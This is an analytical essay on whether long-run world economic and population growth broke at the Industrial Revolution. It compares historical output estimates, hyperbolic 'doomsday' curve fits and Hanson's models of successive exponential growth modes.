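The assumption of near-subsistence income has some support. In remarks added to a 2014 reprint for Equitable Growth, De Long admits that economists who lack data can "make data up out of thin air", then explains why the result is reasonable. Well-fed preindustrial populations with plenty of land, such as European settlers in the Americas, roughly doubled every generation, growing about 2.5 percent a year. From 5000 BCE to 1345, world population grew by only 0.07 percent a year, and scarce food is the obvious candidate for what limited it. Skeletons also suggest poor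 nutrition. Adult men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches before agriculture and today.

That evidence shows that most people were poor, but not whether average income was $400 or $600, or whether it drifted upwards over a few centuries. For total output, such differences matter little next to a 42-fold rise in population. They matter much more for output per person, where the later rise looks so sudden because it follows a long flat stretch.

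### De Long's alternative

De Long estimates ancient incomes from population growth instead of assuming that they stayed flat. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. De Long applies this relationship to earlier population growth, and his figures imply an income of about $340 per person when population barely grows.

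Roodman doubts that the relationship holds so far back. In a Malthusian economy, population growth cancels out gains in income, whereas in the nineteenth century population and income rose together for generations. De Long's results also disagree with the estimates Maddison later published. De Long estimates that income rose by 22 percent between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison estimates that it fell by 3 percent. Over the next five centuries, De Long estimates a rise of only 4 percent, compared with 25 percent for Maddison.

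A smaller problem is that De Long smooths population growth by averaging neighbouring periods without weighting them by length. For the year 1, the thirteen years up to 14 CE count as much as the two centuries before them.

De Long's other innovation directly affects the bend. Standard output figures value old and new goods at recent prices but leave out the benefit of having more kinds of goods to choose from. De Long writes that he would be extremely unhappy to keep his current income but lose everything invented since 1800. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods. De Long reckons that about three-quarters of world spending is on goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplies growth since then by an extra factor of four. He calls this choice somewhat arbitrary and also publishes a series without the extra factor.

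Comparing the two series shows how much the adjustment matters. The table gives the average annual growth of world output in each.

| Period | Without new goods | With new goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1800 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 1750 to 1800 | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 1800 to 1850 | 0.75% | 1.44% |
| 1850 to 1900 | 1.55% | 2.24% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1.93% | 2.62% |
| 1950 to 2000 | 3.92% | 4.61% |

De Long spreads the fourfold increase evenly over the two centuries after 1800, which adds 0.69 percentage points to annual growth in that period and leaves earlier growth unchanged. Growth more than doubles at 1800 with this adjustment but hardly changes without it. World output rises 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 in the adjusted series, compared with 59-fold in the unadjusted one.

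New goods surely made people better off by more than the standard figures suggest. But Roodman objects that products also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, a period that brought spectacles, mechanical clocks and printed books. He can't put a number on those earlier gains, so he leaves out De Long's adjustment. That seems the safer choice for anyone looking for a break around 1800, because De Long's adjusted series would show a break even if the economy had none. The choice also matters for later modelling, as Hanson relied mainly on De Long's numbers, according to Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy.

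### How large the errors could be

The History Database of the Global Environment, or HYDE, gives error ranges for its population figures. They grow from 1 percent either way in 2000 to 5 percent in 1900, 25 percent in 1700, 75 percent in the year 1 and 100 percent in 10,000 BCE. HYDE does not give the probability that the true population falls within these ranges.

*Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) gives a central estimate of 4.4 million people for 10,000 BCE, with a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million. The central estimate is close to Roodman's 4 million but does not independently confirm it, because the paper takes most of its figures for years before 1950 from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and one other compilation.

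Roodman tests whether errors of this size would change his model's results. He refits the model twice, once with every output figure lowered and once with every figure raised, each by an amount that depends on HYDE's range for its date. The scale effect moves from 0.55 to 0.49 in one case and 0.62 in the other, so growth still accelerates. However, this test shifts all the figures in the same direction. An error in the figure for a single date could distort the results more, because it raises estimated growth on one side of that date and lowers it on the other.

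The year 1 is the most important example. In the figures Kremer and De Long use, world population is 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth therefore averages 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 and 0.061 percent afterwards, which looks like acceleration. If the true population in the year 1 was 50 percent higher, at 255 million, growth would average 0.042 percent before that date and 0.034 percent afterwards, so it would not have accelerated. A population of 231 million would make the two rates equal, which would require an error of 36 percent, less than half of HYDE's margin.

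Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, accepts this point and thinks real errors could easily exceed a factor of 1.5. But he does not think it helps the case for a sudden break very much. Anyone who discards the early figures also loses one of the main pieces of evidence against smooth acceleration, which was slow growth in the first millennium.

Christiano also argues that the comparison looks different if it runs to 1700. Output grew roughly fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. Had it grown at that rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have risen about 13,000-fold by the year 1, and the estimates are not wrong by nearly that much. He acknowledges that an error in the estimate for the year 1 could still shrink the difference considerably. If the economy only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same rate would imply a hundredfold rise over the previous 10,000 years, which is quite believable.

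### Evidence from radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate ancient populations without the atlas by collecting radiocarbon dates for charcoal, bones, seeds and other organic remains from a region and counting how many fall in each period. If more people leave more remains, a rise in the count suggests a rise in population.

Garfinkel reviewed several datasets of this kind. They often show a region growing slowly, then surging within a particular millennium. The researchers typically attribute the surge to the start of intensive agriculture. Roodman calls this his favourite part of Garfinkel's work, because it suggests that farming accelerated growth separately in different places. Garfinkel considers the best-grounded datasets at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth.

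Christiano doubts that the counts can show changes in growth when people are also changing how they live and what they make. A band of foragers that settles, builds houses and stores grain may leave far more datable material without growing in number. The count would then surge at the start of farming even if the population did not. He stresses that he has not studied the technique in depth and would like to hear from someone who has.

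He also objects to how Garfinkel reads the curves. Two exponentials fit each region well, but the date where they join varies from region to region, and random variation around a smooth trend can produce similar shapes. It would help if archaeologists dated intensive agriculture independently of the surge in growth, but Garfinkel isn't sure that they do, and concedes that some may define it as whatever farming set off the surge. He puts the chance that radiocarbon data are more or less useless for this question at about one in three.

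Even with good data, these studies would mainly tell us about the agricultural revolution. They could show that growth sometimes changes abruptly, which would make an abrupt change around 1800 less surprising, but they could not show that one happened then.

### The latest Maddison figures

Researchers have continued Maddison's work since his death. The current version of the Maddison Project Database is the 2023 release, which came out in April 2024. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Historical Development News* lists no newer one. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, which draws on the database, gives April 2027 as the expected date of its next update.

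The release covers 169 countries up to 2022. Its biggest change for early history is the amount of data. Maddison's original dataset had 158 observations from before 1820, and the new one has nearly 2,800, partly because it includes annual estimates where earlier versions gave one figure every fifty years. France, Poland and Spanish America are among the places with new annual series.

Most estimates of ancient output are still indirect. Researchers typically start with wages and the share of people living in towns, then use a model to work out total income. Only a few places, such as England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514, collected enough tax data for a more direct calculation.

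Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, also change how the database compares countries. They keep Maddison's 1990 price comparison as the anchor for historical incomes, but add a 2011 comparison for recent decades and a 1909 comparison between Britain and the United States. As a result, American income per person in the database now catches up with British income in about 1880 instead of the early twentieth century.

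China shows how strongly later data can affect earlier estimates. Researchers work backwards from a recent income level, so the faster they think China has grown since 1950, the poorer it must have been before. With official growth rates and the 2011 prices, Chinese income between 1890 and the early 1950s came out well below subsistence, which can't be right. The new release uses lower growth rates that avoid the problem.

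The University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project* (2024) describes pockets of growth before 1820 and a world economy that began to accelerate only afterwards. Average income rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, or about 1.3 percent a year. The claim about earlier centuries rests on long series for 13 countries, and the database's regional estimates start in 1820. The release therefore gives a much better picture of the places with good records, but no new world total for 1500 or 1700. Our World in Data's chart of world output since the year 1, updated in July 2026, still combines the new release with Maddison's 2010 figures.

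### How precisely the data can date a break

Maddison's world figures skip from 1700 to 1820, so they can't show when growth changed between those years. In Roodman's series, output grows by about 0.5 percent a year over the period. Steady growth at that rate would produce the same two figures as growth of 0.3 percent a year until 1780 followed by a sharp break, in the middle of the Industrial Revolution, to 0.9 percent.

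Before 1500, the years for which Maddison gives estimates are much further apart. A burst of growth from 1050 to 1350 would appear in his figures only as slightly faster average growth between 1000 and 1500.

*Anthropogenic land-use estimates for the Holocene; HYDE 3.2* has a population figure for every thousand years before the year 1, every hundred years until 1700 and every ten years until 2000. Roodman suspects that many of these figures are interpolated, meaning they were read off a smooth line drawn between older estimates. Interpolated figures add no information and can make a change look more gradual than it was, so Roodman leaves them out of his model.

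Annual estimates for single countries add information, but the figures for individual years are not reliable. *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* discusses a series in which income per person falls 15.6 percent in one year and recovers in the next. It concludes only that 1546 was a rather bad year and 1547 a much better one. Averages over a decade or more are safer, and Britain has some of the best records for calculating them.

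## Fitting one formula to all of history

Anyone who thinks the Industrial Revolution was not a break needs a rule of growth that held both before and after it. The simplest candidate is the exponential. The main alternative is the hyperbola, which researchers have fitted to world population and output over hundreds or thousands of years, with mixed success.

### Could growth have been steady all along?

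Freitas-Groff was replying to Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, who had argued that human life barely changed until industry transformed it. Freitas-Groff agrees that the absolute gains since then are far larger than all earlier ones. But going from $2 billion to $4 billion is the same relative progress as going from $40 trillion to $80 trillion, and he thinks relative progress may have been steady. He got the impression of steady progress throughout history from books such as *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, and admits that this may be bias. He also admits that if only the degree of growth changed, the calculations he had seen favoured a double exponential over an ordinary exponential.

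World output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, a factor of 46,000, or about fifteen and a half doublings. At a constant growth rate, output would have doubled every 776 years, but the latest doubling took 19 years.

The exponential through those two endpoints is far too high for 1820 as well as for 1700. It puts world output in 1820 at $61.6 trillion, about 83 times the estimate of $741 billion. With roughly a billion people alive, average income would have been around $60,000, six times what it was in 2019. The curve also gives $72.4 trillion for 2000, nearly twice the recorded $36.8 trillion, and poor records of the ancient world can't explain that error.

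Suppose instead that the modern figures are right and that, as Freitas-Groff suggests, poor measurement hides growth in the early ones. World output grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1820 and 2019. If it had always grown at that rate, it would have been about $4,400 in the year 1000 and $400, enough to keep one person alive, around the year 900. For constant exponential growth to fit, the estimate for the year 1000 would have to be too high by a factor of about 27 million.

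An exponential fits over a short enough period. Roodman notes that income per person in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 percent a year, so those two centuries alone would suggest exponential growth. But at that rate income halves every 41 years going backwards, so in 1500 it would have been less than 1/200 of its 1820 level, or a few dollars a year.

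Even within the window, the pattern holds only for income per person. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If income per person grew at its average rate in both decades, total output growth fell from about 4.6 percent to 2.4 percent.

### When a hyperbola reaches infinity

Rearranging the hyperbola's formula gives the number of years left until infinity from a starting value y₀:

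y₀^(−B) / (s × B) = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Under the formula, an economy growing at 1 percent a year reaches infinite output in 100 years if B is 1, and in 200 years if B is 0.5. When B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A doubling that takes 400 years is followed by one that takes 200, then 100, then 50, and the total never exceeds 800 years, however many doublings there are.

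### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to world population. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth because animals compete for food and space, as happens with fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans might be different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population could be better at overcoming natural hazards, and so could grow faster.

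They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out those that seemed to be copies of others. Their best fit was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This curve is a hyperbola with a B of about 1.01, and it typically missed the paper's population estimates by about 7 percent. The date when the curve reaches infinity had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the paper's headline date of Friday, 13 November 2026 was far more precise than the calculation supported. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the 13th was von Foerster's birthday and the choice was a joke.

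On November 13, 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, according to the formula, population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

The table compares the formula with the population figures in Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and, for 2019, with Roodman's figure.

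| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 16 million | 4 million |
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 833 million | 900 million |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2019 | 23 billion | 7.6 billion |

From 1650 to 1990, the formula stays within about 12 percent of every figure Kremer lists. That period includes the whole Industrial Revolution and thirty years of data that von Foerster and colleagues did not have. The fit is worse before 1650. The formula's result is nearly half too low for the year 1 and four times Kremer's figure for 10,000 BCE. The good fit that von Foerster and colleagues found over two thousand years therefore depended partly on which estimates they used.

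The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993, but the population's growth rate had departed from the formula earlier. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, so it rises from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 2.7 percent in 1990. Actual growth was about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then fell. Because the population had been slightly above the formula's prediction, it did not fall below the prediction until the 1990s.

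The change came from people having fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a means of holding the population steady, and estimated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, takes this as evidence that von Foerster never expected doomsday in 2026. According to Roodman, births per woman worldwide did halve, from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Cohen attributes this to people choosing to have fewer children, a possibility the formula leaves out.

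### Kremer's regression

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted population against time. Kremer, who theorized that more people produce more inventions, fitted the population's growth rate against its size. This tests the growth equation more directly because it shows whether larger populations grew faster.

Kremer divided the years from 1 million BCE to 1990 into 37 periods, and compared the population at the start of each with its average growth over the period. The best-fitting line was

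growth rate in percent = 0.524 × population in billions − 0.002

On the fitted line, a population of 1 billion corresponds to growth of about 0.5 percent a year, and 3 billion to about 1.6 percent. The slope is twenty times its standard error, which is strong evidence against constant exponential growth. The constant term is indistinguishable from zero, as it should be if the growth rate is proportional to population. The line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates.

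Three other sets of population estimates give slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. Kremer also let growth rise with population to the power B, and got values of B from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the latest ones. The evidence that growth accelerated is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular hyperbola.

The 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because much of it comes from the twentieth century, when both population and growth were far higher than before. When Kremer gives long periods more weight, the line explains only 62 percent of the variation. The early growth rates vary a good deal. Between 1000 and 500 BCE, population grew by 0.14 percent a year from a base of 50 million, over five times what the line predicts. Growth did not exceed that rate again until after the year 1000, when there were five times as many people.

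The line's errors also tend to keep the same sign from one period to the next. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which is about 2 when successive errors are uncorrelated, is only 1.10. Kremer suspects that the relationship changed around 200 BCE, but warns that the apparent break could be due to chance.

Kremer denies that population growth accelerated only after the Industrial Revolution. In his figures, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. But that comparison depends heavily on the doubtful population estimate for the year 1.

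Kremer also tested for a break in 1800. He found none in the data up to 1990, but could find one when he ended the sample in 1960. Presumably, in the full sample, the slowdown after 1960 offsets the unusually fast growth between 1800 and 1960. Kremer thinks an increase in research productivity around 1800 is plausible, so even the best-known regression in favour of a single curve doesn't rule out a change at the Industrial Revolution.

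### Nielsen's straight line

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, makes a much stronger claim, which is that the Industrial Revolution had no effect at all on the path of world output. The argument starts from the simplest hyperbola, with a B of 1:

y = 1 / (a − k × t)

Here a and k are constants. Taking the reciprocal of both sides gives

1/y = a − k × t

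A plot of 1/y against time is a straight line that falls to zero at the date when y becomes infinite. The line would bend downwards if growth suddenly sped up and upwards if growth slowed.

Nielsen plots the reciprocal of Maddison's figures for world output and finds a straight line from 1000 to 1955 that would reach zero in 1972 if extended. After 1955 the points bend upwards from the line. He sees no downward bend around 1750, 1900 or any other date before 1955. Every part of a straight line is like every other part, so he argues that no point on it can mark a change from slow growth to fast growth. On this view, the takeoff is an illusion and there is no cause of it to find.

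Nielsen mainly disputes the economist Oded Galor's unified growth theory, in which a long Malthusian era of stagnation gives way to sustained growth. Nielsen (2016), in *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Absence of Takeoffs*, quotes Galor as dating the takeoff of developed regions to the start of the nineteenth century and that of poorer regions to around the start of the twentieth. Nielsen checks six regions and reports no takeoff in any of them.

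The method can detect a large, abrupt change. If world output had grown by 0.1 percent a year until 1800 and 2 percent a year afterwards, the line would have become twenty times steeper in 1800. World output clearly did not follow that pattern.

But smaller changes are hard to see on the chart, particularly recent ones. Output rose from $120 billion in 1000 to $741 billion in 1820, so its reciprocal fell by 84 percent, and everything since 1820 has to fit into the bottom sixth of the chart. For 1913, Nielsen's curve gives output of about $2 trillion. Roodman's series gives about $2.7 trillion, more than a third higher, yet the gap takes up less than 2 percent of the chart's height. Between 1870 and 1913, Nielsen's curve grows by 1.3 percent a year, while output in Roodman's series grows by 2.1 percent. That difference matters to a reader looking for the effects of industrialisation, but it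 is nearly invisible on the chart.

Small early values take up most of the space on a plot of reciprocals. Nielsen acknowledges that reciprocals magnify the errors in these values, and that large gaps in the data rule out detailed analysis before 1500. Maddison's world figures include only five points for the line from 1000 to 1820, and the estimate for the year 1 differs from the curve by 77 percent.

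Another problem is that Nielsen's line for Western Europe reaches infinity in 1929, but his line for the whole world does so in 1972, and a part of the world can't become infinite before the whole. He avoids the contradiction by having Western Europe leave its line between 1900 and 1910. But the world stays on its own line until 1955, so faster growth elsewhere must have made up for the European slowdown. For those decades, at least, the world's straight line seems to result from offsetting changes, which makes it poor evidence for a single unchanging process.

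Nielsen also defines a takeoff narrowly, as growth that follows stagnation and begins when Galor's theory predicts. In his analysis, African output follows two different lines, and the second, starting around 1820, is 4.2 times as steep as the first. He attributes this change to colonisation and does not count it as a takeoff, because output was already growing. That may be a fair reply to Galor, but a growth process can change without stagnating first.

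His basic point about hyperbolas is correct, and few of these problems affect it. His conclusion that the Industrial Revolution left growth unchanged is a minority view, and he describes the opposing interpretation as generally accepted.

### Output per person as a ratio of two hyperbolas

Income per person seems harder to reconcile with a smooth curve, because it stays almost flat for centuries and then shoots up. Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical analysis of historical income per capita distributions*, argues that dividing one hyperbola by another produces this pattern.

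His curve for output reaches infinity in 1972, and his curve for population does so in about 2055. Dividing the first by the second gives

income per person = constant × (2055 − t) / (1972 − t)

With his parameters, this works out as

income per person = $441 + $36,800 / (1972 − t)

In the year 1, the second term is only about $19. The 83-year gap between the two dates of infinity hardly matters when both are nearly two thousand years away, but it matters more as 1972 approaches. The formula gives an income of $460 in the year 1, $519 in 1500, $683 in 1820 and $2,100 in 1950. The parameters never change, but on an ordinary chart the result looks like stagnation followed by takeoff.

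This is useful because it shows that the shape of the income curve is not enough to establish a change of regime. Nielsen goes further and says there was no stagnation, because the curve always rises. But it rises by only 13 percent in the first fifteen centuries, which is too little to distinguish from no growth using the available estimates, so whether to call it stagnation is mostly a question of wording.

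The curve also misses part of the later rise. It gives about $1,060 for 1913, but Roodman's series implies roughly $1,500. Nielsen notices a departure around 1900 but calls it minor and temporary.

A deeper problem is that the formula does not explain why output began to grow faster than population, which is much of what historians want to know about the Industrial Revolution. In a purely Malthusian economy, the curves for output and population would reach infinity on the same date. Nielsen's curves take off only because the dates differ, and he estimates that difference from the data.

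### How many hyperbolas?

Von Foerster and colleagues thought the human population had followed the same curve for a very long time. They wrote that Charlemagne could have used the population figures available in his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

Kremer's figures support the claim about Napoleon. Population grew by 0.45 percent a year between 1750 and 1800. With a B of 1, that puts infinity 224 years after the middle of the period, in about 1999. But an observer making the same calculation from growth between 1000 and 500 BCE, which was 0.14 percent a year, would have put infinity in about 30 BCE, two thousand years too early.

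Nielsen's own work on population points to the same problem. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen 2015) shows that an exponential fits the data badly, but finds that one hyperbola is not enough either. It uses three, covering 10,000 to 500 BCE, 500 to 1200 CE, and 1400 to 1950. The first would have reached infinity around 103 BCE. Instead, growth fell from 0.25 percent a year in 500 BCE to 0.06 percent in 500 CE. The change between 1200 and 1400 was much smaller, and coincided with the Mongol conquests, famines and the Black Death.

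The Industrial Revolution falls well inside the last of these stretches, so Nielsen again finds no break there. He calls the whole history remarkably stable. But he has to change the formula's parameters in antiquity and again in the Middle Ages, so he is no longer fitting one formula to all of history. These changes also show that population growth can leave one path and settle on another.

Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, find even more changes. They combined estimates from many sources into a smoothed series of 206 points since 10,000 BCE, then plotted the growth rate against population on a log-log chart. Exponential growth is a flat line on this chart, and hyperbolic growth is a rising one. The series alternates between the two, with periods of roughly exponential growth that include 5500 to 1700 BCE and 1100 to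 1680 CE. From about 1680 to 1966, growth is hyperbolic, following a curve that reaches infinity in 2026, very close to the date in the 1960 paper.

Taken at face value, the chart shows a change in the pattern of growth about eighty years before the conventional start of the Industrial Revolution. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues link this change to the scientific revolution and Newton's *Principia* of 1687. That dating seems too precise for data of this kind. They calculated growth rates from a smoothed series, and smoothing can move or blur a turning point, especially when the original estimates are decades apart. They also report disturbances in the pattern until about 1790.

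The data for the change after 1966 are much better. Since then, population has grown roughly in proportion to the number of years since 1919, so its growth rate has fallen from about 2 percent a year in 1966 to about 1 percent in 2024. The authors call this "reversed criticality", because the date at which the formula gives an infinite growth rate is now in the past instead of the future. For almost sixty years, the growth rate has fallen as world population has risen, whereas the hyperbola requires both to rise together.

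## Fitting a sequence of growth regimes

If one curve can't fit all of history without new parameters partway through, the obvious alternative is a formula with changes in growth rate built in. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* asks whether fast modern growth came from continuous acceleration or from a new growth mode, and names Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* as the main attempt to explore this question. Roodman says Hanson was also the first to study world output, not just population, over such a long period.

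Hanson wrote the first version in 1998 and revised it several times. The May 2000 version details the data, two models and their estimates. The abstract of a later version describes the same two models and reports, in rounder figures, that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

### The data

The May 2000 series has 54 points from 2 million BCE to 2000 CE. For dates from 10,000 BCE onwards, Hanson uses De Long's figures and expresses output as the number of people it could support at bare subsistence. For earlier dates, he replaces Deevey's figures with two newer ones, 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE.

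With about 4 million people alive in 10,000 BCE, those two figures imply that population doubled about every 220,000 years before 750,000 BCE and every 250,000 years afterwards. These rates look like steady exponential growth, but they depend on Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BCE, and his own inputs multiply to 9.65 million. If 9.65 million people had been alive then, population would have fallen by more than half by 10,000 BCE, and there would be no steady hunting mode.

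The modern end of the series has a different problem. Hanson uses De Long's preferred figures, which include the fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods. The allowance raises the growth of world output in the twentieth century from about 19-fold to 37-fold, and it makes growth step up in 1800, the date in dispute.

### Adding exponentials together

Hanson's first model adds up several exponentials. He looks for the starting sizes and growth rates that make the squared errors in the logarithm of output as small as possible. Working with logarithms means that an estimate twice too high counts equally in the Stone Age and in 2000. The May 2000 version gives this fit:

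| Mode | Doubling time | Largest mode from | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | More than 6.3 |

The sum of exponentials has an average error of 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. These percentages presumably refer to the logarithm of output, because the errors in output itself must be larger. Between 1000 and 500 BCE, for instance, estimated world population doubled, while Hanson's farming mode grows by only 50 percent. When output is enough to support 100 million people, a 1.8 percent error in the logarithm means output is off by a factor of about 1.4, and a 10 percent error by a factor of about 6. The sum of exponentials still fits much better than the hyperbola, but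 it doesn't match ancient output to within a couple of percent.

Hanson had to add the unnamed mode to slow the changeover from farming to industry. He reports that the fit is visibly much worse without it.

### Why a new mode need not look sudden

A sum of exponentials can accelerate very gradually. Without industry, the sum has only the farming mode, which grows at a constant 0.08 percent a year, and the unnamed mode, which grows at a constant 1.2 percent. The growth rate of the whole economy is the average of these two rates, weighted by each mode's share of output.

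At first the slow mode produces nearly everything, so the total grows at nearly the slow rate. The ratio of fast output to slow output grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between the two growth rates. For the fast mode to go from 10 percent of the total to 90 percent, this ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 9, which is an 81-fold increase. If r₁ is the slow rate and r₂ the fast one, that takes

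ln(81) / (r₂ − r₁)

years, or about 390 years with these doubling times. The table follows the changeover, counting from the date when the modes are equal.

| Fast mode's share of output | Date | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 412 years before | 0.09% a year |
| 10% | 197 years before | 0.19% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.64% |
| 90% | 197 years after | 1.1% |
| 99% | 412 years after | 1.2% |

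If the two modes produce equal output in 1730, as in Hanson's fit, the fast mode accounts for 10 percent of output in about 1533 and 90 percent in about 1927. The growth rate never rises faster than about 0.3 percentage points per century. People living through the change would not notice a break, and a historian with a long series might well describe it as steady acceleration. Yet the economy ends up growing fifteen times as fast as it did at the start, because a different process has taken over.

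Extrapolated back to the year 1, the fast mode in the example makes up about four billionths of world output. Roodman puts world output that year at $78 billion, so the entire mode would have produced around $330, less than the average person's income. The formula has no starting date, but if the mode was a real part of the economy, it must have started later or grown differently when it was small.

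The changeover is faster when the growth rates are further apart. In a direct switch from a doubling time of 860 years to one of 15 years, the new mode's share of output would rise from 10 to 90 percent in 97 years.

### Letting old and new modes interact

A plain sum treats the old and new economies as neighbours that don't affect each other. In practice a new way of producing things may take land and workers from the old one, or make it more productive. To allow for this, Hanson combines the modes with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For an old mode x and a new mode z, total output is

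(x^a + z^a)^(1/a)

The growth rate is still a weighted average of the two modes' rates, but the weight on the new mode is now

w = z^a / (x^a + z^a)

When the power a is 1, output is the sum of the two modes and w is the new mode's share of it. A higher power gives more weight to the larger mode, so the weight shifts more quickly from one to the other as z overtakes x. If a is infinite, output equals the larger mode, and the growth rate jumps the moment z overtakes x.

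A power below 1 instead keeps the weights closer to one half, so the new mode affects overall growth while it is still small, and the old mode continues to hold growth down after the new one has overtaken it. Hanson says that the two growth rates add at a power of zero, but the formula gives their average as the power approaches zero from above. The time the new mode's weight takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent is the same as before, divided by a.

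Hanson reads a power above 1 as a sign that the new mode substitutes for the old one, and a power below 1 as a sign that they complement each other. The May 2000 version gives these estimates:

| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Power for the changeover to this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | Not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

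This model has as many free parameters as the sum of four exponentials, and its total squared error is 8.5 percent smaller.

With these estimates, the weight on farming takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, and the weight on industry takes about 430. Hanson calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth, which makes sense when each is measured in doubling times of the new mode. By that measure, the change to farming takes less than three doublings, and the change to industry takes about 68.

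Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming. That is plausible, but he has only one power for each transition, and the estimate for the transition to farming depends on population figures from a period with very poor evidence.

He also describes the farming transition differently in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, where he writes that his model predicts smooth acceleration from around 100,000 years ago to nearly full-speed farming about 5,000 years ago, much like the acceleration between 1600 and 1900. Such a long transition is hard to reconcile with a power of 2.4 and a midpoint of 4856 BCE.

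Metaculus' *Phase Transitions and AGI*, an essay based on Hanson's data, gives rougher durations of about 1,000 years for the farming transition and 200 for the industrial one. It argues that each transition was fast compared with the doubling time of the old mode. That holds for the longer durations too, since 430 years is less than half the farming economy's doubling time. Whether the Industrial Revolution counts as fast depends on whether it is compared with the old economy or the new one.

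### The formula decides the date

In the sum of exponentials, industry becomes the largest mode in 1903, though the unnamed mode has already overtaken farming in 1730. In the CES model, industry takes over in 2020, more than a century later than in the first model. Any of these three dates could be taken as the break, but only 1730 is close to the conventional start of the Industrial Revolution.

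Yet the two models describe much the same history. This table compares De Long's growth rates, including new goods, with the rates implied by Hanson's published parameters.

| Period | De Long | Sum of four exponentials | CES model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 to 1800 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 1800 to 1850 | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 1850 to 1900 | 2.2% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
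| 1950 to 2000 | 4.6% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The models never differ by more than about 0.3 percentage points, but both miss De Long's figure for 1900 to 1950 by more than that. They date the takeover differently because they imply different eventual growth rates. Industry grows at 4.7 percent a year in the sum, so the transition is almost over by 2000, whereas it grows at nearly 12 percent in the CES model, so the economy is not quite halfway through the transition by then.

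The later date makes the old growth mode harder to interpret. If industry was still the smaller part of the economy in 2000, the old mode can't just be farming, because it has to include most offices and factories. Hanson accepts this and suggests science as something that had been growing at the new rate since before the transition. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every fifteen years since around 1750, a time when world output took roughly a century to double. Counts of important discoveries doubled every twenty years, and the number of American engineers every ten. On this reading, the new mode is the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, and the old one is the slower spread of seeds and tools between neighbours. Hanson thinks the matching rates support this only weakly, and with several measures of science to choose from, one was likely to match.

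Hanson also refitted both models using only the data up to 1900 and checked their predictions for the next hundred years. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the 37-fold increase in his data. The CES model, which he prefers, predicted only a 22-fold increase. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, from 6.3 to 6.4 years, but its estimate of when industry takes over moved from 2020 to about 2060. Hanson concludes that his timing estimates are less reliable than his growth rates.

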